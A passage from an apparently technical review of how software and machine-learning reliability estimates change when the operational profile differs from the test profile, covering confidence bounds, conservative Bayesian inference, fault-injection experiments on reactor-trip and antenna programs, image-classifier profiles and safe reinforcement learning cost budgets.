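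$$(1-b)^N=\alpha\quad\Rightarrow\quad b=1-\alpha^{1/N}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}.$$

For 95 per cent confidence, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is about 3.0, and for 99 per cent it is about 4.6. A claim that the pfd is at most 0.001 therefore needs about 3,000 clean tests at 95 per cent confidence and about 4,600 at 99 per cent.

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) explain that 95 per cent confidence in a bound means that a system worse than the bound would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that this particular system is good enough.

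At Sizewell B, testers put the software-based protection system through 5,000 simulated demands to support the required probability of failure per demand of 0.001. By the formula, 5,000 tests without a failure give a 99 per cent confidence bound of about 0.0009. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives these figures and lists the conditions that *IEC 61508* sets for this kind of calculation. The test data must have the same distribution as the demands in operation. There must be more than 100 independent tests, none may fail, and the testers must have an adequate way of detecting failures.

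A nuclear protection system can meet most of these conditions. It normally resets after shutting the reactor down, so one test does not affect the next, and a failure is easy to recognise because every simulated incident should lead to a shutdown. Matching the distribution is harder, because the number of tests for each kind of incident must be proportional to how often that incident will occur, and the frequency of a rare incident may be little more than an informed guess.

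### The bound when the profiles differ

Bishop and Povyakalo worked out what a clean record still supports when the test profile is wrong. Let stratum $i$ have an unknown pfd $c_i$, and suppose that it passed all of its $n_i$ tests. Let $p_i$ now stand for its share of demands in operation; its share of the tests is $n_i/N$. The pfd in operation is $\sum_i p_i c_i$, and the probability of the clean record is

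$$\prod_i(1-c_i)^{n_i}.$$

The confidence region contains every combination of stratum failure rates for which this probability is at least $\alpha$. The bound is the largest value of $\sum_i p_i c_i$ in the region.

A computer can find that maximum for any given set of numbers, but there is no simple exact formula. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore replace $(1-c_i)^{n_i}$ with $e^{-n_i c_i}$, which is never smaller. This makes the region slightly larger, so the resulting bound can only err on the cautious side. Taking logarithms turns the condition into

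$$\sum_i n_i c_i\le\ln(1/\alpha).$$

The product $n_i c_i$ is the expected number of test failures in stratum $i$, and at 95 per cent confidence the total across strata is at most 3.0. Each expected test failure in stratum $i$ adds $p_i/n_i$ to the operational pfd, so the worst case assigns as much of the 3.0 as possible to the stratum with the highest $p_i/n_i$. If the failure rate there reaches 1 before the 3.0 is used up, the remainder goes to the stratum with the next highest ratio, and so on. Bishop and Povyakalo call this "bin-filling", where each stratum is a bin that can contribute at most $p_i$ to the pfd.

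One bin holds the whole allowance if the worst stratum had at least $\ln(1/\alpha)$ tests, which means three tests at 95 per cent confidence or five at 99 per cent. The bound is then

$$b=\max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln(1/\alpha).$$

With fewer tests in that stratum, the formula remains valid but gives a looser bound than necessary. Dividing this bound by the bound for matching profiles gives the scale factor, which is the largest ratio of a stratum's share in operation to its share of the tests. This ratio is the largest importance weight, which also limits how much a measured average cost can change. With a scale factor of 10, 3,000 tests give the same bound as 300 tests with matching profiles, because extra tests in other strata cannot make up for the shortage in the stratum with the largest ratio.

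### Six tests in a stratum

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the bound with 3,000 failure-free tests in five strata, then move a probability of 0.1 from the most common stratum to the rarest.

| Stratum | Tests | Share of tests | Share in operation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1 |
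| 5 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.8 |

The 95 per cent bound is about 0.001 before the shift; after the shift, the formula gives 0.051 and the exact calculation gives 0.040. The exact figure is easy to check by hand. A stratum that fails on 39 per cent of its demands has a 5 per cent chance of passing six tests, since $0.61^6$ is about 0.05. If 10.2 per cent of demands come from that stratum, the system fails on 0.102 × 0.39 = 0.040 of all demands.

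An earlier formula by Ehrenberger uses the average of the ratios $p_i/n_i$, weighted by the shares in operation, whereas Bishop and Povyakalo use the largest ratio. In this example, one stratum is badly tested, but the four well-tested ones lower the average so much that the formula gives less than a sixth of the exact bound. A tester who relied on it would claim far more than the tests support.

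### Extra tests for rare strata

To protect the bound against an increase of $\Delta$ in a stratum's share, the tester adds $N\Delta$ tests to that stratum, which here is 3,000 × 0.1 = 300. The next table gives the 95 per cent bound for several test plans, first under the expected profile and then under the worst shift of 0.1 into any one stratum. Bishop and Povyakalo consider all the plans except the one that adds tests in proportion, which I include for comparison.

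| Test plan | Total tests | Expected profile | Worst shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,000 | 0.0010 | 0.040 |
| 300 more in stratum 3 | 3,300 | 0.0010 | 0.0023 |
| 1,500 more, in proportion to the original | 4,500 | 0.0007 | 0.029 |
| 300 more in every stratum | 4,500 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 |

Adding 300 tests to stratum 3 removes most of the problem and increases the total number of tests by 10 per cent. The worst shift is then into stratum 1, which has only 234 tests although its share could reach 0.178. With 300 more tests in every stratum, the original bound holds for any profile in which no share rises by more than 0.1. Spreading the same 1,500 tests in proportion to the original profile would barely help, because only three would fall in stratum 3.

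A policy that needs fewer tests is to set a minimum number for every stratum. Bishop and Povyakalo give the example of 50 very rare strata with at least five tests each, which adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for 99 per cent confidence in a pfd of 0.001. Five tests are only about 0.001 of 4,600, so this policy protects against small errors in the profile but not against a shift like the one in the example. At the other extreme, a tester who knows nothing about the profile would need about 3,000 clean tests in every stratum for a 95 per cent bound of 0.001, or 15,000 for five strata. All these figures, like the van's reweighted averages, assume that each stratum has the same make-up in the test as in use.

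In *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*, Bishop (2017) replied to a sceptic on a mailing list that a program's input profile can be known in highly constrained situations. The safety analysis of a nuclear plant already estimates how often each kind of incident will occur, and the scale factor can allow for departures from the estimate. A city street has no comparable list of incidents, so a developer of self-driving cars would have to defend both the choice of strata and the share assigned to each.

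### Conservative Bayesian inference

The classical bound does not use anything the assessor knew before testing, such as how carefully the developers worked or how well similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the values of the pfd, and updates it with the test results. This gives a direct statement such as "the pfd is below 0.001 with probability 0.95". But a full prior assigns a probability to every range of values, and few assessors could justify so much detail.

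Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks for much less. In the basic version described by Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the assessor states a probability $\theta$ that the pfd is no worse than some engineering goal $\varepsilon$. Many priors agree with that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the required bound $b$ after the tests. For a clean record, the worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at the goal and the rest just above $b$. Good systems are then only just good, and bad ones are only just bad and so as likely as possible to slip through. The assessor's confidence after $N$ clean tests is at least

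$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^N}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^N+(1-\theta)(1-b)^N}.$$

If the goal is 0.0001 and the required bound is 0.001, an assessor who is 90 per cent sure beforehand that the goal is met needs about 830 clean tests to reach 95 per cent confidence in the bound, while one who is 50 per cent sure needs about 3,300. The classical calculation requires 3,000, so CBI can require more or fewer tests, depending on how much confidence the assessor can justify in advance.

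Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended the method to predictions about future demands. One comparison asks how many tests are needed to be 99 per cent sure that the next 46 demands will all succeed. With a uniform prior, under which every pfd between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the answer is 4,602 tests without a failure. The conservative version keeps only the uniform prior's probabilities for three ranges, divided at 0.000001 and 0.0001, and assumes the worst case within them. It needs 46,861 tests. If one test fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. The uniform prior gives a pfd below 0.0001 a probability of only one in 10,000, so the conservative version can place nearly all the probability on the most damaging value above that. Unexamined details of a prior can therefore change the number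 of tests required by tens of thousands.

Such calculations normally treat every demand as an independent draw from one unchanging profile. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, state that their results apply only while the operating environment stays the same and the software has no significant updates. "Conservative" describes the choice of prior, which does not protect against a change in the mix of demands.

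### A clean record that lowers confidence

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, shows how much this can matter with an invented example in which self-driving cars operate in five kinds of conditions. The riskiest conditions have an expected accident rate of 0.0066 per mile, and the assessor expects them to make up 10 per cent of driving. The cars then cover 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in the riskiest conditions.

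Popov updates both the accident rate in each condition and the operational profile. The expected rate falls in all five conditions because there were no accidents. But he gave the initial profile the weight of only 100 miles, so the new mileage raises the expected share of the riskiest conditions from 10 to about 23 per cent. As a result, the overall expected accident rate rises from about 0.0023 to 0.0025 per mile, and confidence that the true rate is at most 0.002 falls from 41 to 36 per cent. CBI, which treats all 500 miles alike, raises that confidence to 54 per cent.

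The result depends on treating the 500 miles as a sample of future use. That is reasonable if the cars were carrying ordinary passengers. If engineers had deliberately sent them into bad conditions, the mileage would be no evidence of how often customers will drive in them, and the profile should not have changed. Popov also assumes that safe driving in one condition provides no information about the others, which he acknowledges may be hard to justify.

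In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad reply that the CBI calculation would have been conservative compared with Popov's if it had included the operating conditions. Their example is a monitor that approves or blocks a self-driving car's planned movements, and can fail either by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. After about $9\times10^{11}$ correct decisions and one failure, restoring 95 per cent confidence takes about $10^{13}$ more successes if the analysis distinguishes the two types of failure, roughly a thousand times as many as if it only counts failures. Both sides therefore accept that leaving out known detail can make a cautious method optimistic. A tester who has recorded the stratum of every demand should include that information in the analysis.

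### Doubts about independence

Successive miles on the same quiet road resemble each other, so the second mile adds less evidence than the first. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests*, Salako and Zhao let the assessor have some doubt about independence. Their model has one extra parameter, the probability that a failure follows a failure. With a 5 per cent prior probability that the tests are positively correlated, conservative confidence rises with the number of failure-free tests up to a peak, then falls towards zero as more are added.

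The decline occurs because a longer clean record is stronger evidence that the test results are correlated. If they are perfectly correlated, every test has the same result as the first, so a system with a pfd of 0.0001 passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999. For an ordinary system with independent tests, the probability of a clean record keeps falling as the number of tests grows. Even a small initial suspicion of a problem with the tests, such as all of them being easy or the equipment that should detect failures being broken, therefore eventually dominates. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao found that a clean record can sometimes give less confidence than one with a few failures, presumably because scattered failures are evidence against strong correlation.

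### Updating the estimate in use

A fleet in service can record its own operational profile, which makes it possible to correct the test plan after launch. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, proposed a loop that counts how often vehicles enter each stratum, recalculates the risk, and orders more tests if the risk exceeds a limit. Leaving aside the factors for how common and how severe a hazard is, the estimate is

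$$\sum_i\frac{p_i}{n_i+2}$$

where $1/(n_i+2)$ is the expected failure rate of a stratum after $n_i$ clean tests, starting from a uniform prior. The number of tests that minimises this sum grows roughly with the square root of a stratum's share. A stratum with a hundredth of another's share therefore gets about a tenth as many tests, which builds in some extra testing for rare conditions.

Haensel and colleagues tried the method on simulated cars that moved from one city to another with a different street pattern. They divided driving inputs such as speed and direction into 200 strata and set a limit of 0.0001 on the estimated risk. The cars needed almost no extra tests while they stayed in the first city, many during the move, and few again once the new profile had settled. With a fixed number of extra tests per cycle, the estimated risk eventually passed the limit. Adding tests whenever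 the estimate was in danger of exceeding the limit kept the estimate below it.

The estimate is an expected value, so the true failure rate may well be higher. In the five-stratum example above, the estimate rises from 0.0016 to 0.014 when the profile shifts, while the 95 per cent bound rises from 0.001 to 0.040. The estimate starts higher than the bound because every stratum begins with an expected failure rate of one half. The loop also adds new counts to all the old ones, so a long history in the first city makes it slow to adjust to the second, where the cars are already driving.

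### Confidence from past operation

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, consider a more modest claim than a bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd): that no accident will happen over some limited future period. They start from a probability that the system has no dangerous faults. If this is 0.9, a period of accident-free operation supports about 94 per cent confidence that a further period five times as long will also be accident-free.

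The figure comes from the worst case among the faults that might exist. A frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a very rare one will probably not appear in future operation. The most damaging fault is therefore one of intermediate frequency, which in this example had roughly a 70 per cent chance of not appearing so far. An operator can begin with a few vehicles and extend the service as the safe record grows. If the fleet grows at a constant rate, future operation accumulates faster than past operation did, so one safe year supports the same confidence for only about another year and a half.

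Bishop and colleagues assume that neither the vehicle nor its mode of use changes, which they consider realistic for a truck in a mine but not for consumer cars at their present pace of development. If the use does change, the initial 90 per cent probability that the system has no dangerous faults still stands, because a system without such faults is safe under every profile the claim covers. Only the additional confidence gained from safe operation depends on the old mix. A single accident, however, would invalidate the whole argument. Bishop and colleagues doubt that a complex driving system could justify such a high initial probability, although a simple safety monitor might.

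### The charge of pessimism

A confidence bound is a ceiling on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. If the bound's assumptions hold, a system with a higher failure rate would probably have failed a test. In the five-stratum example, the ceiling rises fortyfold when the profile shifts. This scale factor measures how much of the assurance from testing is lost and does not predict how the failure rate will change. Software without faults would still never fail, and if the only fault were in stratum 5, the shift would reduce the actual failure rate by a fifth, because that stratum's share falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

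Popov objects that CBI is also too pessimistic to be useful once accidents occur. With two accidents in the 500 miles, CBI gives a confidence of about 0.003 per cent that the accident rate is at most 0.002 per mile, compared with 34 per cent from his own model. Salako and Muhammad (2025) respond to a similar complaint about cases where conservative confidence drops to zero. They call it "misguided" because the method is only as pessimistic as the assessor's stated beliefs and observations permit, and they say the remedy is stronger evidence. Their reasoning is sound, but it is less help to a regulator who has to choose between two imperfect cars, since the worst case may give both a confidence near zero.

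How much the pessimism matters depends largely on how hard it is to run more tests. For a protection system on a simulator, 300 extra demands lower the ceiling from 0.040 to 0.0023, and they are so easy to run that there is little reason to argue about the method. For road driving, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle meets a target of one serious accident per 100 million kilometres takes about 300 million kilometres without such an accident, even with a perfectly matched profile. To allow for night rain rising from 1 to 5 per cent of the distance, as it did for the van's trips, the developer would have to drive another 12 million kilometres in night rain.

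## Experiments on software with known faults

Experiments on programs with known faults measure how much failure rates rise when the profile changes, whereas a confidence bound only limits how much they could rise. Experimenters switch on one fault at a time, run the program on inputs drawn from one profile, and count the failures. Repeating the count under a second profile gives the change in the failure rate, apart from sampling noise.

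### Rescaling by how often code runs

Bishop used two such programs in 2002 to check his method of rescaling a reliability bound. The method concerns software that a team is still repairing. Suppose a fault causes a failure with probability $\lambda$ on each test, and the team fixes it as soon as it shows. The probability that it survives $T$ tests and then causes a failure on the next run is $\lambda(1-\lambda)^T$. This is small for a frequent fault, which the team has probably removed, and also for a very rare one. It is largest when $\lambda=1/(T+1)$, and even then it is less than $1/(eT)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. For a program that starts with $N$ faults, the probability of failure after $T$ tests is therefore below

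$$\frac{N}{eT}.$$

With 12 faults and 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.00044. It holds under any profile, provided the software is tested and used under the same one.

To allow for a different profile, Bishop divides the program into segments, which are stretches of code without branches. Let $q_j$ be the average number of times that segment $j$ runs per test, $q'_j$ the same number in use, $L_j$ its length in lines, and $L$ the length of the program. The bound is then multiplied by the scale factor

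$$S=\sum_j\frac{L_j}{L}\,\frac{q'_j}{q_j}.$$

This needs four assumptions beyond those behind the original bound:

- Each fault lies in a single segment.
- The failure rate from a fault is proportional to how often its segment runs.
- Every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault.
- The rates at which segments run capture everything that matters about the profile.

Bishop concedes that the second assumption is open to challenge. If customers start to send longer faxes, the fax code may run as often as before but fail more often. He expects violations of the other assumptions to do less harm. For example, an uneven spread of faults matters only if the faults cluster in segments whose use rises or falls more than average.

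In an example program with three ten-line segments, the first segment always runs and then passes control to one of the other two. If the tests split evenly between these two branches and 99 per cent of actual use goes down one of them, the formula gives a scale factor of 1, because the increase in one branch offsets the decrease in the other. If the tests split 99 to 1 and actual use splits evenly, the rarely tested branch runs 50 times as often in actual use as in testing, and the scale factor is 17. The confidence bound for failure-free tests takes the largest ratio among the strata, whereas Bishop's formula averages the ratios over all lines of code. His result is therefore an average over possible fault locations, and a program whose faults all lie in the worst segment could exceed it.

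### The reactor-trip and antenna programs

Bishop's first program, TRIPV, came from an experiment in which separate teams wrote software to the same specification. TRIPV calculates a nuclear reactor's power from sensor readings and decides whether to shut the reactor down. Bishop ran it for 10,000 cycles with each of three kinds of random input. Uniform inputs make all sensor values equally likely, normal inputs cluster in the middle of the range, and inverse normal inputs cluster at the two ends. He then calculated the scale factor for each combination of test inputs and inputs in use.

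| Inputs in use | After normal tests | After inverse normal tests | After uniform tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 6.17 | 0.90 |
| Inverse normal | 346 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Uniform | 115 | 3.20 | 1 |

Much of the program's logic checks for readings near the limits of the range, and normal inputs seldom reach it. Under normal inputs, 6 of the 140 reachable segments never ran. Testing the program with normal inputs and then using it with inverse normal inputs raises the bound by a factor of 346, from 0.00044 to about 0.15 for 12 faults and 10,000 tests. Bishop gives a segment that never ran a nominal rate of $1/(eT)$. For 10,000 tests he prints this as 0.00037, but the formula gives 0.000037. If he used the printed figure, the factors of 115 and 346 are too low.

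All the factors in the table are predictions about the bound. Bishop also calculated the largest factor any profile could produce, by assuming that every segment runs as often as it can. This came to 6.6 after uniform tests, 10 after inverse normal tests and 1,059 after normal ones. He compares these maxima with scale factors of 1.21, 6.17 and 346, which he calls "actual". But those are the highest values in each column of the table, and they also come from counts of code execution, not from measured failure rates.

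The measurements came from long runs with each of the 12 known faults switched on in turn. From the 12 rates, Bishop calculated how the program's failure rate would fall during testing as faults were found and fixed, and how it would change if the profile switched. After tests with normal inputs, a switch to uniform inputs raised the failure rate by what he describes as several orders of magnitude, but the rate stayed below the rescaled bound. After tests with uniform inputs, a switch to normal inputs lowered the failure rate.

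PREPRO, the second program, came from the European Space Agency and had 28 known faults. It reads a description of an array of antennas and calculates the array's performance. Bishop generated random descriptions under two profiles that differed in how often various antenna features appeared. The predicted scale factor was 1.1 for a switch from the first profile to the second and 3.8 for the reverse. The measured failure rates again stayed within the rescaled bounds, and the first switch reduced the failure rate. The same formula gave a factor of several hundred for TRIPV, possibly because its two profiles were less alike than PREPRO's.

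### Measured rates for six faults

*Estimating PLC logic program reliability*, a later study by Bishop, reports the measured failure rate for every fault. The software was control logic for an industrial machine with motors and position sensors, and had 36 on-off inputs and 10 on-off outputs. One profile set each input on or off with equal probability. The other, which Bishop calls MCDC random, adjusted the input probabilities so that each output had a reasonable chance of being on or off, making a change in one input more likely to change an output. The table gives the probability that each fault causes a failure in a single test.

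| Fault | Uniform inputs | MCDC random inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00020 | 0.008 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.00014 | 0.40 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 0.00015 | 0.40 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 0.00004 | 0.39 | 9,800 |
| 5 | 0.00021 | 0.39 | 1,900 |
| 6 | 0.00002 | 0.30 | 15,000 |

MCDC random testing found all six faults within 486 tests, while uniform testing had found only four after 10,000. The difference is extreme because both profiles are artificial, and no operator would run the machine either way. Still, it shows that the same faults can almost never cause failures under one profile and cause them constantly under another.

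Testing with uniform inputs increases the contrast. Before any testing, switching from uniform to MCDC random inputs would multiply the sum of the six failure rates by about 2,500. After 30,000 uniform tests with repairs, the switch would multiply the expected failure rate by about 10,000. Testing and repair tend to remove the faults that uniform inputs trigger most often, leaving faults 4 and 6, which have the largest ratios.

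Bishop predicted the scale factor from how often each combination of outputs occurred under the two profiles. The average over all combinations was 1,893, but the measured failure rate exceeded a bound rescaled by that average. He therefore preferred a pessimistic factor of 3,775, the average for the six combinations with the largest increases, and reports that the failure rate stayed below the resulting bound. The margin was almost zero, since the rounded rates in the table give a failure probability of 0.29 after 30,000 tests and a bound of 0.28, which are equal within rounding error. In the opposite direction, a switch from MCDC random tests to uniform use reduced the failure rate by two orders of magnitude.

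### The order of the inputs

Two profiles can give the same failure rate per input and still differ in how often a whole episode contains a failure. Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, studied 30 known faults in TRIPV and a sister program, TRIPC. He found that the inputs that trigger a fault form connected regions, which he calls "blobs". A small shift in the inputs can therefore greatly change the failure rate if it moves them into or out of a blob.

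He compared independent uniform inputs with a random walk, in which each reading changes only slightly from one cycle to the next, as real sensor readings usually do. The average failure rate per cycle was very similar, but on the random walk the failures came in bursts with long gaps between them. In one simulation, a fault covered 10 per cent of the input range and the readings moved by at most 3 per cent of the range per cycle. With independent inputs, a program that had just recovered from a failure would run for about nine more cycles on average before the next one. On the random walk, the average was more than 100 cycles, and a program that had already survived 100 cycles ran for more than 1,000 further cycles on average.

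If an episode lasts 100 cycles and has a cost of 1 when it contains any failure, nearly every episode with independent inputs would have a cost of 1, while many episodes on the random walk would have a cost of 0. A test that shuffles its inputs can therefore give the wrong cost per episode even if every input appears as often as it does in real use. Bishop points out that software of this kind will tend to fail sooner when conditions change quickly, for example when a pilot aborts a landing.

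### Studies that found smaller effects

Other researchers in the 1990s, including Musa (1994) in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*, studied how much an error in the profile matters in practice, and their results differed. Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, used PREPRO before Bishop did. They studied reliability-growth models, which predict future failures from those recorded during testing. Because they knew the program's faults, they could compare each prediction with the true reliability under several profiles. Errors in the profile did not greatly affect the accuracy of the predictions, although the effect depended on how accurately the program had been tested.

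Chen, Mathur and Rego, in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates*, tried four such models on randomly generated program structures instead of real software. They found that the error in the reliability estimate grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. The two findings are compatible if the estimate is much more sensitive to large errors in the profile than to small ones. PREPRO also had low scale factors, so the mild result may not carry over to a program like TRIPV.

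Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova (2003), in *Sensitivity of Software Usage to Changes in the Operational Profile*, suggest a possible reason why some programs are less sensitive to a change of profile. They calculated limits on how much the use of each component can change when the profile does. In a European Space Agency antenna program, apparently PREPRO again, the three main components all run fairly often, and the use of any component could change by at most 81 per cent under the change of profile they considered. In a hypothetical version with a loop, the least used component accounted for only 7 per cent of executions, and its limit was 650 per cent. These limits apply to how often code runs and are not measured failure rates. They add that rarely used components often handle errors and recovery, where a failure can be especially serious.

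Evidence from industry is more limited because nobody knows all the faults in a product. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large system whose reliability in customer trials differed from the prediction made during testing, and attributes the gap to differences in the operational profile.

### Recalculating without new tests

If a company expects its customers' habits to change, it could repeat all its tests under the new profile, but this is expensive for something as large as a telephone exchange. Wohlin, in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, proposes a calculation instead. It has six steps:

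1. Take the required reliability from the specification.
2. Estimate how many faults each part of the software contains before testing.
3. Record where testers find faults, and subtract these to estimate how many remain in each part.
4. Record how long each part takes to run.
5. Estimate the probability that each remaining fault causes a failure when its part runs.
6. Simulate use under the new profile and record the time between failures.

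For the second step, Wohlin suggests having several people inspect the same code. The more the faults they find overlap, the fewer probably remain undiscovered.

Wohlin's example is a telephone system with four services, which must run for an average of 50 time units between failures. Inspections give an estimate of 15 faults. Testing under the expected profile finds 7, leaving an estimated 8, and the system meets the requirement. Wohlin then draws random numbers to decide which service each simulated customer uses and whether a fault shows. He removes each fault as it appears. The first six failures come after intervals of 10.25, 1, 6.5, 20, 30 and 27 time units, and only the seventh interval, at 75.75, is longer than 50. The company would therefore have to find more faults before its customers change their habits.

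Wohlin made up all these inputs to illustrate the procedure, so the example is not evidence that the prediction would be right. He says only practical use can show whether it is. Unlike Bishop's formula, the procedure doesn't assume that faults are spread evenly over the code, but it needs a separate fault estimate for every service. If the inspectors miss a fault in a service that later becomes popular, the prediction will be too optimistic.

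### Fair and realistic tests

Bishop's results show that if testers exercise every branch in proportion to the amount of code that only that branch can reach, the scale factor is 1 for every profile. He calls this a "fair" test. If one branch leads to 30 lines and the other to 140, the first should get 3/17 of the runs and the second 14/17, however often customers use them.

The usual advice is to test with a realistic profile. Musa argues that if a team does this and has to stop testing early, the operations customers use most will have had the most testing. A realistic test also measures the failure rate customers will experience, which a fair test does not. Wohlin also prefers tests based on use to tests that aim to cover the code, even when the profile is slightly wrong or slowly changing.

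Bishop does not recommend giving up realistic tests. A perfectly fair test is possible only for simple programs. Loops that repeat a variable number of times and subroutines called from several places make a test less fair. Decisions can also depend on one another. If half the tests should have a value above 10, for example, 90 per cent of them cannot have it above 20. His theory also rested on assumptions that nobody had checked on realistic programs.

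He suggests supplementing realistic tests instead. Testers can write extra tests for the code that runs least, and test individual modules separately so that their rare branches run more often. They can also calculate the largest possible scale factor before accepting the software, then monitor which code runs in use and adjust the bound. For TRIPV, a slight bias towards the ends of the input range reduced the largest possible factor from 6.6 to 5.0. Bishop (2013) adds in a mailing-list post, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, that experience from several sites with different profiles comes somewhat closer to a fair test than experience from one site.

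The two aims can also coincide. In the control logic, 159 tests that followed the machine's normal operating sequences exercised the links between inputs and outputs more effectively than the rest of the customer's tests, which included 9,514 random ones. Tests meant to be realistic can still miss parts of the software when testers misjudge normal use. *Software Operational Profile vs. Test Profile* (Cavamura Jr and colleagues, 2020) found that people use software in significantly different ways even when they perform the same operations, and that faults were concentrated in parts that the tests had missed.

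### Operational profiles for image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that has learned from examples to assign pictures to categories. Counting how often its code runs says little about its faults, because it carries out nearly the same calculations on every picture. The strata have to come from the pictures themselves. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and calculate

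$$\lambda=\sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

where $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. This is the average over strata again, with the cells as strata.

Zhao and colleagues estimate $\mathrm{Op}_i$ with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every recorded input and adds the bumps together. They estimate $\lambda_i$ by sampling inputs within the cell and counting the errors. This tests local robustness, meaning whether the classifier's answer stays correct when an input changes slightly. Counting errors requires a correct answer for each cell, so they make the cells smaller than the shortest distance between two recorded inputs from different categories. If a cell has no recorded inputs, they treat the classifier's most frequent answer there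 as correct. This is a weakness, because a classifier that gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell would appear to make no errors there.

They first tried the method on a classifier that sorts points in a square, which stand in for pictures, into two categories. With the square divided into 62,500 cells, the average error rate was 0.0030 when every cell had equal weight and 0.0049 when each cell was weighted by its estimated probability under the operational profile. The profile raised the error rate because many inputs fell near the boundary between the categories, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

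They then used two standard collections of pictures, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR10. Weighting the pictures by the profile instead of equally lowered the error rate from 0.107 to 0.037 for MNIST, but only from 0.238 to 0.234 for CIFAR10. These rates are higher than the ordinary test error rates of 0.024 and 0.085 because they include slightly altered pictures. The size of the profile's effect depended on how unevenly the pictures were distributed and whether the common ones were easier to classify.

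The method becomes much harder to apply as the number of dimensions grows. A square with 250 cells along each side has 62,500 cells, an eight-dimensional space with the same spacing would have about $10^{19}$, and an MNIST picture has 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. Density estimation depends heavily on the width of the bumps, which is hard to choose in many dimensions, and it also comes to require a lot of storage and calculation.

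Zhao and colleagues therefore used a neural network to compress each MNIST picture to 8 numbers and each CIFAR10 picture to 16, and estimated the profile in the compressed space. Even there they could test only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. At the speeds they report, those tests take about 20 hours of computing for MNIST and 43 for CIFAR10. Testing only the most probable cells also leaves out the rare inputs, where Bishop found the greatest risk from a change of profile. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing enough cells to cover, say, 99 per cent of the probability and assuming the worst for the rest, but that assumption alone would add 0.01 to the error rate, twice the delivery van's entire budget.

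In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) replaced the most probable cells with a random sample of recorded pictures, each weighted by its estimated density. On MNIST, a few pictures had such large weights that the estimate was unstable and its upper confidence limit loose. They also applied the method to a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment such as pipes, compressing each camera picture from about 200,000 numbers to 8. The estimated profile was fairly flat, so weighting barely changed the error rate. The compression kept the main objects but blurred the background. If murky water in the background causes errors, a profile estimated this way could miss a change in how often the water is murky.

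The new weighting also appears to count the profile twice. Dong and colleagues assume that the recorded pictures are a random sample from use. Common kinds of picture therefore already appear more often in the sample, and a plain average of the error rates would reflect the profile. Multiplying by the density gives common pictures extra weight. If those pictures are also easier to classify, the classifier looks better than it is.

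Both papers acknowledge that the assumption may fail, because developers often collect similar numbers of pictures from every category so that the classifier learns all of them well. A density estimated from such a collection reflects the developers' choices rather than the conditions of use. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the profile from pictures recorded in operation, which takes relatively little effort because the pictures don't need labels, and updating it as new ones arrive. An estimate built from old pictures adapts slowly, so they would add a separate method to detect sudden changes.

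## Safe reinforcement learning under changed episodes

When a policy is trained to maximise reward within an average cost budget, its average cost tends to end up close to the budget, so even a modest shift towards episodes with higher costs can put it over. Some of the policy's failures result from training that trades safety for reward, whereas the faults in Bishop's programs were programmers' mistakes.

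### Uneven costs under an average budget

Ma and colleagues developed their per-start method, Feasible Actor-Critic, because a constraint on average cost leaves the safety of any particular starting state largely to chance. During training on one of their obstacle tasks, they estimated the expected cost from each of a batch of states. The limit was 10, equivalent to unsafe actions in 10 per cent of steps. Under a standard average constraint, the costs clustered roughly symmetrically around the limit, so about half the states exceeded it. If more episodes began in those states, the same policy's average cost would exceed the limit. With the per-start method, most states were below the limit.

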